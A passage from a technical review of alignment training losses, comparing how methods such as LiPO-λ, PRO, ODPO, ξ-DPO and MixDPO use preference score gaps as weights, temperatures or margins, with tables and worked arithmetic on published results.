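| Plackett-Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 ± 1.0 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 ± 1.1 | 92.6 | 47.9 ± 1.0 |

LiPO-λ came first in every column. On Reddit posts, it led all-pairs DPO by 2.1 points when judged by the reward model (90.60 against 88.52 percent) but by only 1.2 points when judged by PaLM 2, where the 95 percent intervals overlap. On Anthropic HH, it led by 3.1 points when judged by PaLM 2, and the intervals don't overlap. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, it led by 1.4 and 1.0 points when judged by PaLM 2, and both pairs of intervals overlap.

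Human raters preferred LiPO-λ by a wider margin. Three people judged each set of three anonymous outputs, one per ranking loss. On Reddit posts, the majority chose LiPO-λ in 40 percent of cases, all-pairs DPO in 19 percent and Plackett-Luce in 16 percent, with no clear winner in the rest. On dialogue, the figures were 27, 20 and 20 percent. With the larger policy, LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO on Reddit posts by only 27 percent to 25 percent. The benefit seems to shrink as the policy improves, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

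Liu and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt on Reddit posts. Most losses performed better with more than two, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. Longer lists supply both more gaps and more positions, so the result doesn't show which of them helps. Lists of two would be more informative, because the position factor is then 0.369 for every pair and LiPO-λ reduces to DPO weighted only by the gap.

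The squared-error loss did worst, although it uses the scores more fully than LiPO-λ does. It pulls each implicit reward towards the response's score, and Liu and colleagues conclude from its failure that score values alone are not enough and that comparisons between responses are critical. Part of the problem may be that the targets are too high. The scores average 0.5 in every list, so the loss pulls the average implicit reward towards 0.5. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, a response with that reward is about 22,000 times as probable as under the reference policy. For responses drawn from the reference policy, the average log ratio cannot exceed zero, because making some responses more probable makes others less probable. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7, as Liu and colleagues did, loosens this limit somewhat.

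Their results partly support this explanation. A variant with a logistic function, in which a score of 0.5 corresponds to an implicit reward of zero, did better but was still far behind the pairwise losses. With the reward model, it reached 64.1 percent on Reddit posts and 71.4 percent on Anthropic HH. A softmax loss that uses the scores as target proportions reached 75.4 and 73.2 percent. Of the four losses tested that use the sizes of the scores, only LiPO-λ beat the losses that use the order alone.

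### Gaps or positions?

LiPO-λ adds both the gain factor and the position factor to all-pairs DPO. Liu and colleagues ran an ablation that removed one factor at a time, setting it to 1 for every pair while keeping the other. The full weight, which includes both factors, did best on both datasets.

The version with a constant gain factor removes only the gaps, so its lower win rate is direct evidence that they contributed. Their contribution is probably small. Unless position weighting is harmful by itself, the gaps can account for no more than LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO, which was 2.1 points on Reddit posts and 1.5 on Anthropic HH with the reward model.

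The OpenAssistant experiment suggests that the position factor matters. LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO by 1.6 points, although the data contained only ranks. If that small lead isn't chance, it must come from the positions or from the fixed spacing of the gains. It is about as large as the PaLM 2 lead on Reddit posts, where real gaps were available.

The reward model's role makes the attribution harder still. Liu and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training data, choose the best checkpoint of each run and produce the first set of win rates. It matched human preferences on 73 percent of held-out summary pairs and 70 percent of dialogue pairs, so many of its gaps must have the wrong sign. LiPO-λ gives the most weight to the pairs that this model scores furthest apart, so the same model is likely to score the resulting outputs highly. This could explain why LiPO-λ's lead on Reddit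 posts was larger when judged by the reward model than by PaLM 2, but it can't explain the Anthropic HH result, where the lead was larger under PaLM 2.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Two other groups have compared the DCG weight with all-pairs DPO while developing their own methods. Zhao and colleagues tested the DCG weight, under the name LambdaRank, with eight responses per prompt. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, reran LiPO-λ on Anthropic HH, also with eight responses. The table shows win rates from judges that did not label the training data. The opponents differ between the papers, so win rates can be compared only within a row.

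| Source | Policy and test | All-pairs DPO | DCG weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | T5-large, Reddit | 67.1 | 68.3 | +1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | T5-large, Anthropic HH | 44.8 | 47.9 | +3.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | T5-XXL (11B), Reddit | 82.4 | 83.8 | +1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | T5-XXL (11B), Anthropic HH | 68.8 | 69.8 | +1.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen1.5-0.5B, Anthropic HH | 33.9 | 35.6 | +1.7 |
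| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen1.5-1.8B, Anthropic HH | 56.2 | 63.0 | +6.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 57.2 | 58.7 | +1.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 82.8 | 86.1 | +3.3 |

All eight differences favor the DCG weight. Several are within the margin of error, but the agreement across three groups and several model families makes a modest real benefit likely. However, when Zhao and colleagues also scored their policies with two reward models, the DCG weight came slightly behind all-pairs DPO on both, at both model sizes. One of those reward models had labelled the training data, which should have given the weighted loss an advantage because its weights came from that model's scores.

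Neither group tested the DCG weight with a constant gain factor, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the gaps. One of Zhao and colleagues' baselines compared the best response with each of the others, using no weights and no gaps. It gave Mistral-7B a win rate of 86.7 percent on AlpacaEval, slightly above the 86.1 percent for the DCG weight. The DCG weight also concentrates on pairs that include the top-ranked response, so this emphasis may be enough to explain the improvement over all-pairs DPO. The DCG weight did better on MT-Bench, with 69.1 percent against 63.4 for best-against-the-rest and 61.6 for all pairs, but that benchmark has 80 questions, so its lead over best-against-the-rest amounts to between four and five questions.

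Comparisons with ordinary DPO on single pairs can make the gain look much larger. Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four scored responses per prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, LiPO-λ won 25.3 percent of comparisons and DPO won 15.1 percent. They report no all-pairs DPO result for this experiment, so the 10-point difference combines the effect of the weights with that of having more responses. They included all-pairs DPO in their experiment with the vision-language model Qwen-VL-Chat, where LiPO-λ led it by 2.0 points on the benchmark MM-Bench and by 0.4 on the benchmark MM-Vet.

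### Optimizing the ranking measure itself

Both groups later replaced the weighted pairwise loss with a smooth approximation of NDCG, which the policy can maximize directly. The gaps affect NDCG through its gains. If the policy completely reverses the correct order of the spread list, NDCG falls from 1 to 0.61. For the close list it falls only to 0.99, so correcting the order improves it very little.

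The difficult step is sorting, which has no useful gradient. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a table of soft positions, in which a response can be, for instance, 70 percent in first place and 30 percent in second. A temperature controls how sharp the positions are. The program multiplies the table by the gains to get an expected gain at each position, then applies the discounts. Their best results came from a fairly loose approximation. Closer approximations had more of the flat stretches found in true NDCG, where there is no gradient, and win rates fell.

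Zhao, Wang and Yin first called the method ordinal preference optimization and later published it as permutative preference alignment, in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025). In the first version's experiments on Mistral-7B, the method averaged 80.9 percent over four tests, against 80.7 for the DCG weight and 78.3 for all-pairs DPO, so optimizing the measure directly barely improved on the simpler weight.

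One ablation in that version changes the gain function but keeps the gaps. Zhao and colleagues replaced the exponential gain $2^{\psi}-1$ with the score $\psi$ itself, which has almost the same shape between 0 and 1. The win rate of Qwen2-0.5B, with the preference model as judge, fell from 64.3 to 63.5 percent. At another value of $\beta$, it rose from 63.9 to 64.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues say that the gain has to give the correct order and reflect how close the responses are. Testing whether it has to reflect closeness would require replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order.

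Zhou and colleagues' direct ranking preference optimization (DRPO) sorts the responses through a fixed series of comparisons between neighbours. Each comparison mixes the two neighbours in proportions that depend on the difference in their values, instead of swapping them outright. DRPO also drops the implicit reward and ranks responses by their average log probability per token, plus an adjustment that depends on rank.

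On Anthropic HH with Qwen1.5-0.5B, DRPO won 42.8 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, 7.2 points more than LiPO-λ. When Zhou and colleagues put the implicit reward back, the win rate fell to 38.3 percent, so more than half of that lead came from how DRPO scores each response. When they replaced NDCG with a loss that only matches each response to its correct position, the win rate fell to 33.1 percent, but this change removes both the gaps and the position discounts. The four discount functions they tried gave win rates between 40.4 and 43.4 percent, all within the margin of error. They never changed the gains alone, so their results don't isolate the effect of the gaps either.

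### Gaps between solutions to a math problem

Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) applied the DCG weight to mathematical reasoning in tree preference optimization (*TPO*), which uses solutions that branch from a shared beginning. For each of 10,795 problems, they collected ten solutions, most generated by continuing a correct solution from some intermediate step. ChatGPT then compared each one with the correct solution and scored it from -100 to 100. These scores must be mapped to between 0 and 1 before the weight is computed, since a raw score of 95 would have a gain of $2^{95}$.

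Wrong solutions can differ in quality, because one may go wrong at the first step and another at the last. A correct-or-incorrect label omits this difference, and the scores captured it only roughly. Liao and colleagues report that ChatGPT tended to give either high or low scores, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 69, so many gaps must be close to zero or close to the maximum.

On four math benchmarks, Qwen2-7B-Instruct averaged 54.43 percent with the full method, 53.27 percent with a pairwise logistic loss on the lists, and 50.9 percent with DPO on single pairs. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct averaged 73.36 percent with the full method and 72.65 percent with the pairwise logistic loss. Removing the weight removes both the gap and the position, so even a clean version of this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the gaps.

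The pairwise logistic baseline may not isolate the effect of the weight. Its Qwen2 scores match those the paper reports elsewhere for DPO comparing the best response with each of the others, to the second decimal on all four benchmarks. If they come from the same run, the baseline used fewer pairs than the full method. It may also have lacked the method's other component, which adjusts the implicit reward of each reasoning step according to how similar the two solutions are at that point. Removing that component alone lowered the score by 0.4 points on Qwen2 and 0.3 on DeepSeekMath. If the baseline lacked it, the weight and the extra pairs would together account for about 0.7 and 0.5 points.

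Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that weights should always rise with the gap. Liao and colleagues trained ordinary DPO with a correct solution as the preferred response and varied the average score of the rejected one from 7 to 86. DPO did best when the rejected solutions had moderate scores. They suggest that the policy learns little from very bad solutions, and that very good ones are too close to the preferred solution to learn from. Other things equal, though, the DCG weight is largest for the widest gaps. The groups of rejected solutions overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of up to 68 points, so the best gap size remains uncertain.

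### Labels that only look like gaps

The most recent test on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters uses the same formula without measuring any gaps. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to answer in languages such as Korean and Swahili. Each prompt had four responses: a preferred and a rejected answer in the target language, and the English versions of both. The researchers set the order themselves, ranking the preferred answer in the target language first, the preferred English answer second, the rejected answer in the target language third and the rejected English answer last.

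All three weighting schemes beat uniform weights on AlpacaEval. With uniform weights, the policy tended to revert to English. These results are good evidence that some kinds of pairs deserve more weight than others. But the labels follow the same hierarchy for every prompt, whether the preferred answer is much better or only slightly better than the rejected one. The weights therefore reflect how much the researchers cared about language and quality in general, not the gap between two particular answers.

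Their main scheme, called nDCG2, also shows how much the position factor can alter the meaning of a gap weight. It keeps the gain factor but bases the position factor on how many places apart the two responses are in the policy's ranking. For a distance of $m$ places, the position factor is

$$\frac{1}{D(m)} - \frac{1}{D(m+1)}.$$

This is 0.369 for neighbours and 0.131 for responses two places apart. On the spread list (0.99, 0.50, 0.01), the weights become 0.211 for the best and middle responses, 0.150 for the middle and worst, and 0.128 for the best and worst. The pair with the widest gap now has the smallest weight, whereas it had the largest under the original DCG weight. Both schemes performed well in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A formula that contains the gap can still give wider gaps less weight within a list, so if wider gaps are meant to count more, it helps to calculate the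 weights for an example first.

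## Putting the gap inside the loss as a temperature or margin

Weighting a pair's loss scales its gradient, but the gradient still shrinks over the same range of reward differences regardless of the gap. Putting the gap inside the loss changes that range. A temperature scales the policy's values before they are exponentiated, while a margin shifts the reward difference at which the gradient begins to shrink.

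### Temperatures in preference ranking optimization

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, built their method, PRO, on the Plackett-Luce loss. PRO replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference policy:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The basic version uses only the order. Song and colleagues object that it treats a response that is barely worse like one that is far worse. Their full version divides each value by a temperature equal to one over the gap. At stage $k$, when $y_k$ competes with everything below it, the loss is

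$$-\log \frac{e^{s_k/T_{kk}}}{e^{s_k/T_{kk}}+\sum_{i>k} e^{s_i/T_{ki}}},\qquad T_{ki}=\frac{1}{\psi_k-\psi_i},\qquad T_{kk}=\min_{i>k}T_{ki}.$$

Descriptions of PRO as a loss that ignores score values therefore apply only to the basic version. The training objective also includes a supervised loss that directly raises the probability of the best response.

Suppose a reward model gives three responses scores of 2, 1.9 and -1, and the policy gives all three an average log-probability of -1. The first stage works out as follows:

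| Response | Gap to best | Temperature | $s_i/T$ | Share of the sum | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | | 0.33 | -3 | 0.05 | +2.85 |
| Near-tie | 0.1 | 10 | -0.1 | 0.90 | -0.09 |
| Worst | 3 | 0.33 | -3 | 0.05 | -0.15 |

The worst response gets 1.65 times the push of the near-tie, although its gap is 30 times larger. This happens because log-probabilities are negative. Dividing -1 by the near-tie's high temperature brings it close to zero, so the near-tie takes a share 18 times larger than the worst response's. This kind of loss pushes hardest on the competitors with the largest shares, so the difference in shares cancels most of the difference in gaps.

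More generally, the push on a lower response at a given stage is proportional to $g\,e^{-g|s|}$, where $g$ is its gap and $s$ is its log-probability. The push grows with the gap until $g = 1/|s|$, then shrinks. If all three log-probabilities were -2 instead of -1, the near-tie would get 11 times the push of the worst response.

The second stage corrects much of this. It compares only the near-tie and the worst response, and with two responses left, both have the same temperature. The near-tie is pushed up by 1.45 and the worst response down by 1.45. Over both stages, the pushes on the best response, the near-tie and the worst response are +2.85, +1.36 and -1.60, compared with +0.67, +0.17 and -0.83 for the basic version.

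The pushes add up to zero in the basic version and to +2.61 in the temperature version. The best response always gets the lowest temperature in its stage, so the temperature version raises it much more than it lowers the others. The supervised loss is also meant to raise the best response.

### When the temperature helps

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's HH dataset, first with its original pairs and then with a third response added from either Alpaca or ChatGPT. They removed the temperature and the supervised loss separately and together. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 100, given by a reward model not used in training. BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference answers, is in parentheses.

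| Training lists | Full PRO | No temperature | No supervised loss | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 55.4 (21.5) | 55.0 (21.4) | 53.3 (9.9) | 46.2 (5.1) |
| With Alpaca, three responses | 58.7 (22.1) | 58.4 (21.3) | 59.7 (18.3) | 32.3 (2.1) |
| With ChatGPT, three responses | 68.0 (23.1) | 68.4 (23.0) | 67.8 (21.8) | 43.2 (6.3) |

The temperature adds 0.3 points on two datasets and subtracts 0.4 on the third when the supervised loss is included, but adds 7, 27 and 25 points when that loss is removed. PRO's lead over DPO on the original pairs (55.4 against 52.8) and on the ChatGPT lists (68.0 against 64.1) remains without the temperature, so weighting by the preference gap doesn't explain it.

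Song and colleagues suggest that the temperature reduces the penalty on responses almost as good as the preferred one, and that the supervised loss has a similar effect because it gives the best response more weight. The arithmetic above suggests a simpler explanation, that the temperature mostly helps by raising the best response. Results on the original pairs partly test this, because with two responses the temperatures are equal and the upward and downward pushes balance. On those pairs the temperature raises BLEU only from 5.1 to 9.9, compared with 2.1 to 18.3 and 6.3 to 21.8 on the longer lists. Song and colleagues didn't run a proper test, which would need temperatures that favor the best response just as much but ignore the scores.

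An experiment on math problems gave a similar result. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and sampled eight solutions to each. Each solution's score was the average of three ChatGPT ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. They trained LLaMA-7B with PRO and a supervised loss, with and without the temperature. They also tried a constraint that blocks the gradient through the lower-ranked solution, so that the loss can raise the probability of better solutions but can't directly lower that of worse ones.

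| Accuracy on GSM8K (percent) | No constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| PRO with temperature | 18.7 ± 0.3 | 25.8 ± 0.5 |
| PRO without temperature | 7.2 ± 0.8 | 25.4 ± 1.0 |

The supervised loss alone reached 20.8 percent. Without the constraint, the temperature recovered 11.5 points, but PRO still scored below the supervised loss alone. The temperature made no clear difference when the constraint was used.

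The results fit better with the temperature limiting the damage from lowering the probability of decent solutions, which the constraint does more thoroughly, than with Wang and colleagues' explanation that it penalizes solutions more heavily when the gap is wide. Their explanation can't be complete, because their supervised model gave correct solutions an average log-probability of about -0.47 per token, and at that level the push within a stage peaks at a gap of about two points. A solution nine points below the best would be pushed only a sixth as hard as a solution two points below.

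### The temperature as a slope

With two responses, PRO's loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-g(s_w-s_l)})$. The gap $g$ sets the slope of the curve, just as $\beta$ does in DPO, and the push is $g\,\sigma(-g(s_w-s_l))$. A wide gap gives a strong push while the order is wrong, but the push shrinks faster once the order is right, so a near-tie can then get the stronger push. For example, when $s_w-s_l=2$, a pair with a gap of 3 gets a push of 0.007, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 gets 0.045.

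*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a high $\beta$ as a filter because it stops the training of pairs that the policy already separates well. The paper also cites results from an earlier method, β-DPO. As $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43 to 33 percent on data with small gaps and rose from 7 to 31 percent on data with large gaps. This supports a steeper slope (a higher $\beta$) for wider gaps, at least when one slope is used for a whole dataset.

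### Margins compared with multipliers

A margin leaves the slope alone and moves the curve sideways. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, added one to DPO and called the result ODPO:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \Delta=\hat r_w-\hat r_l,\qquad m=\alpha\, f(\psi_w-\psi_l).$$

Here $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the margin. With $\alpha = 0$, the loss is ordinary DPO. The gap can come from a classifier, a reward model or human labels of preference strength. Llama 2's developers used such human labels to set margins in reward models.

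Suppose a judge perceives each reward with Gumbel noise and picks whichever response seems better. The judge then picks the preferred response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and sees it as better by more than $m$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta-m)$. ODPO maximizes the second probability. The margin is a soft minimum, so the loss keeps falling after $\Delta$ passes $m$.

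The next table shows the push on the preferred response when the gap is 3 and enters the loss in different ways.

| Reward difference $\Delta$ | No gap | Multiplier of 3 | Margin of 3 | Slope of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.27 | under 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |

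At a difference of 0, the multiplier gives a push of 1.5 and the margin gives 0.95. Beyond a difference of about 0.85, the margin gives the larger push. If the policy can fit every pair, a multiplier changes how fast it learns each pair and which pairs it learns first, but as the difference grows, the push shrinks by the same proportion as it would without the multiplier. A margin changes how far apart the rewards move before the push becomes small.

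The distinction between a multiplier and a margin is less sharp when training is limited in length, because a larger multiplier also keeps pushing a pair apart for longer. The push drops to 0.05 at a difference of 2.9 when the loss ignores the gap, 4.1 with the multiplier and 5.9 with the margin. For pairs the policy already orders well, a multiplier of $w$ has almost the same effect as a margin of $\log w$.

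When preferences conflict, multiplying by the gap and using it as a margin can favor different responses. In the earlier example, where a majority mildly preferred a short answer and a minority strongly preferred a long one, multiplying each vote by its gap favored the long answer. Using the same gaps as margins favors the short answer by 0.40, close to the 0.41 obtained by ignoring the gaps. A margin cannot raise the push from a single vote above 1, which limits how far strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. This limit is a drawback if the gaps measure how much people care, but a safeguard if the largest gaps are often errors.

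Margins are also harder to scale. Multiplying all the weights by 10 has little effect with an optimizer such as Adam, but multiplying all the margins by 10 changes the target separation between responses. The margin is in units of implicit reward, so its meaning depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 3 corresponds to raising the preferred response's probability, relative to the other's, by a factor of about 400. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about ten trillion.

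### What ODPO's logarithm does

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set the margin to the logarithm of the gap, with $\alpha = 1$. Substituting $m=\log g$ into the loss gives

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\log g)=\log\!\big(1+g\,e^{-\Delta}\big).$$

For gaps below 1 the margin is negative, so the preferred response can score lower than the other and still meet the margin. When $g\,e^{-\Delta}$ is small, the loss is close to $g\,e^{-\Delta}$, as it would be with a multiplier of $g$. ODPO with a logarithm therefore acts like a weight for many pairs, even though it is written as a margin.

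In their sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, using a classifier for the scores. A review scores 1 plus the classifier's confidence if it is classified as positive, and 1 minus the confidence if negative. Since the confidence is at least 0.5, the scores of two reviews differ by between 1 and 2 if their sentiments are opposite, and by at most 0.5 if they match. Taking logs gives margins between 0 and 0.69 for opposite sentiments and at most -0.69 for matching ones. At a reward difference of 0, DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5, whereas ODPO gives opposite pairs between 0.5 and 0.67 and matching pairs at most 0.33. ODPO's main effect is therefore to reduce the weight of matching pairs. Discarding those pairs might have worked nearly as well, but the experiment has no such baseline.

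Amini and colleagues trained models with both methods, using many values of $\beta$, and compared how well each method increased positive sentiment while staying close to the starting model. They counted how many results from each method were on the Pareto front, meaning that no other result beat them on both measures. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text.

| Task | Preference pairs | Share of the front from ODPO |
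|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 100% |
| Positive sentiment | 7,500 | 66% |
| Positive sentiment | 10,000 | 100% |
| Less toxicity | 8,000 | 100% |
| Less toxicity | 9,000 | 100% |
| Less toxicity | 10,000 | 57% |

These shares show which method was ahead but not by how much. The toxicity experiment is more informative. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO. On sentiment, Amini and colleagues report the clearest advantage at 5,000 pairs, though the shares show no steady trend.

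Both tasks are unusually favorable to a gap-aware loss, because a classifier determines both the gaps and what counts as success. The summarization experiment used human ratings on a seven-point scale, where a gap of one point gives a margin of zero and a gap of six points gives a margin of 1.8. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J 6B with both losses and had GPT-4 compare the summaries for 100 posts. At five sampling temperatures, increasing from zero, ODPO won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent of the comparisons. Only the 62 percent result is clearly above chance.

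Their ablation on 5,000 sentiment pairs compared three margins: the logarithm of the gap, the gap itself, and the difference between the logarithms of the two rewards. All three beat DPO. With the logarithm of the gap, the policy reached an average reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence (a measure of distance from the starting model) of 0.4. With the plain gap, it reached that reward at a KL divergence of about 1. This is expected from the formulas, since the plain gap makes every margin positive and pushes every pair further apart. In a separate test with 7,500 pairs, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increased both the reward and the KL divergence.

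Amini and colleagues report similar results against SLiC-HF, which uses the same margin for every pair but also has a different loss function. They didn't compare ODPO with a multiplier, so their results support using the gap but don't show that a margin is the best way to use it.

### Margins on a list

ODPO trains on pairs, but it extends to a list by summing over every pair:

$$\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\hat r_i-\hat r_j-m_{ij})}\big).$$

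If the margin is proportional to the gap, the margin between the best and worst responses equals the sum of the margins between neighbouring responses. Implicit rewards spaced in proportion to the scores therefore meet every margin exactly. Margins based on the logarithm of the gap don't add up this way, but they are only minimums, so the policy can still meet them all by spacing the implicit rewards further apart.

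The choice of function matters more on lists with small gaps. The table shows the push on the best response for the earlier score lists, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), with implicit rewards of 1, 0 and -1. The push on the worst response is equal and opposite, and the middle response gets no push.

| Loss over all pairs | Spread list | Close list |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 0.39 | 0.39 |
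| Margin of twice the gap | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Margin of the log of the gap | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Multiplier equal to the gap | 0.25 | 0.005 |

A positive margin pushes the spread list harder but leaves the close list almost unchanged, so it doesn't stop the policy from separating responses that are nearly interchangeable. A logarithmic margin does stop this, with results close to those of the multiplier. A developer mainly worried about noise in near-ties therefore needs margins that go below zero, or a weight such as the one in LiPO-λ.

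### Margins and sensitivities without an outside gap

Some recent methods also adjust the margin or the slope, but derive the adjustment from the policy itself. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate margin for each pair, and ξ-DPO sets one margin for the whole dataset. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed $\beta$ with a distribution shared by all pairs.

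| Method | What it adjusts | Where the adjustment comes from | Use of an outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | Temperature of each comparison | Gap between scores | Sets the temperature |
| ODPO | Margin of each pair | Gap between scores | Sets the margin |
| Dynamic target margins | Margin of each pair | Policy's current reward difference | Selects the training pairs |
| ξ-DPO | One margin per dataset | Starting model's reward differences | Selects the training pairs |
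| MixDPO | One distribution of $\beta$ | Learned during training | None |

Only PRO and ODPO measure the gap using scores from outside the policy. This difference is easy to miss because papers on the other methods also discuss reward gaps and preference strength.

Sun and colleagues start from SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability as the reward and subtracts the same margin from every pair's reward difference. Their method keeps the average margin fixed but gives larger margins to pairs that the policy already separates well and smaller ones to pairs that it separates poorly or orders wrongly. A penalty keeps the margins from becoming too unequal. They reason that a small reward difference signals an ambiguous or mislabelled pair.

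The paper's example is advice on relieving work stress. Hiking at weekends and stretching at work form an ambiguous pair, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, while sharing worries with friends or family and getting drunk form a clear one, with 0.8 and 0.1. These rewards reflect the quality of the responses, but the method measures how far the policy currently separates them. Early in training, a policy may give sharing worries and getting drunk nearly equal rewards. The method would then lower the margin on this pair, even though it has a clear right answer that the policy has yet to learn.

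It nevertheless improved results on all four models tested. The table shows the average of three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | DPO | DPO with dynamic margins | SimPO | SimPO with dynamic margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.6 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
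| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

When Sun and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the training labels for Mistral-7B, dynamic margins still raised SimPO's average from 23.1 to 24.7. This fits their account, since the policy is likely to rank a flipped pair in the opposite order to its label. A reward model had scored five responses per prompt, and they trained on the highest and lowest. They used those scores only to choose the pairs, so their results don't show whether the reward model's gaps would have made better margins than the policy's own.

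MixDPO borrows from economics, where mixed logit models allow people to differ in how sharply they distinguish between options. It averages the probability of the observed preference over possible values of $\beta$:

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)\big],$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the implicit reward difference before multiplying by $\beta$. Training adjusts the distribution along with the policy. The loss has no information about which pairs carry strong preferences, but it does change how the push depends on $\Delta_\theta$. With the Gamma distribution from which Imai and colleagues start, a pair that the policy orders wrongly by 50 gets a push of about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in DPO with $\beta=0.1$. At a difference of 0, the pushes are about 0.06 and 0.05. MixDPO thus goes easier on pairs that strongly contradict the policy.

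The results depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. On PRISM, which was built to capture differences in people's values, Pythia-2.8B beat its supervised starting point in 51.1 percent of comparisons with DPO, 59.6 percent with a log-normal distribution and 62.3 percent with a Gamma distribution. On Anthropic HH, the same model reached 69.3 percent with DPO, 71.7 percent with the log-normal and only 58.2 percent with the Gamma. Llama-3.2-1B dropped even further on HH with the Gamma, from 71.6 to 54.9 percent. Imai and colleagues treat HH as a dataset with fairly uniform preferences, on which MixDPO should become close to ordinary DPO. The learned distribution did narrow there, but its average also fell, which may partly explain the drop in win rate.

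Fan and colleagues designed ξ-DPO because SimPO's margin is hard to choose. With Pythia-2.8B on small-gap data, lowering the margin from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2 to 49.5 percent. On large-gap data, the same change lowered it slightly, from 31.5 to 30.2 percent. They conclude that the margin should suit the gaps in the data. But they used $\beta=2$ for the small gaps and $\beta=10$ for the large ones. A margin of 6 requires a difference of 3 in average log-probability with the lower $\beta$ but only 0.6 with the higher one, so the 3.2 percent win rate on small-gap data may simply be due to the larger required difference.

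ξ-DPO removes $\beta$ by dividing the difference in average log-probability by the size of the sum:

$$\rho=\frac{s_w-s_l}{|s_w+s_l|},\qquad \text{loss}=\big[\text{LeakyReLU}(\xi-\rho)\big]^2.$$

The ratio $\rho$ lies between -1 and 1. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so the loss barely pushes a pair further apart once its ratio exceeds $\xi$. For example, if the preferred and rejected responses have average log-probabilities of -0.8 and -1.2, $\rho$ is 0.2. With $\xi=0.35$, the loss would push this pair further apart until the rejected response's average log-probability was about twice that of the preferred one.

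Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ to a high percentile of $\rho$, computed over all training pairs under the starting model. They use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model selected the pairs and the 99.9th when a weaker one did, reasoning that a strong model can tell close responses apart. On AlpacaEval 2, with scores corrected for length, ξ-DPO beat SimPO on all four model and dataset combinations, by 1.9 to 3.3 points. AlphaDPO, which adjusts SimPO's margin for each pair using a reference model, beat ξ-DPO on one of the four (58.7 against 57.5 percent).

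An ablation removed LeakyReLU, so the squared error also pulled back pairs whose ratio had already passed $\xi$. This turned the margin from a minimum into an exact target without changing its value. The win rate fell from 57.5 to 21.7 percent, below the starting model's 24.0 percent.

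## Using the scores of the whole list as a training target

The exact target in the ξ-DPO ablation did badly, but it was the same for every pair. Scores can instead set a different target for each response. Unlike a multiplier or a margin, this trains the model to give nearly equal implicit rewards to responses with nearly equal scores.

### The softmax target

The usual method converts the scores and the implicit rewards into two sets of proportions over the $K$ responses:

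$$p_i=\frac{e^{\psi_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{\psi_j/T}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the target and $T$ is its temperature. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between them:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\log q_i.$$

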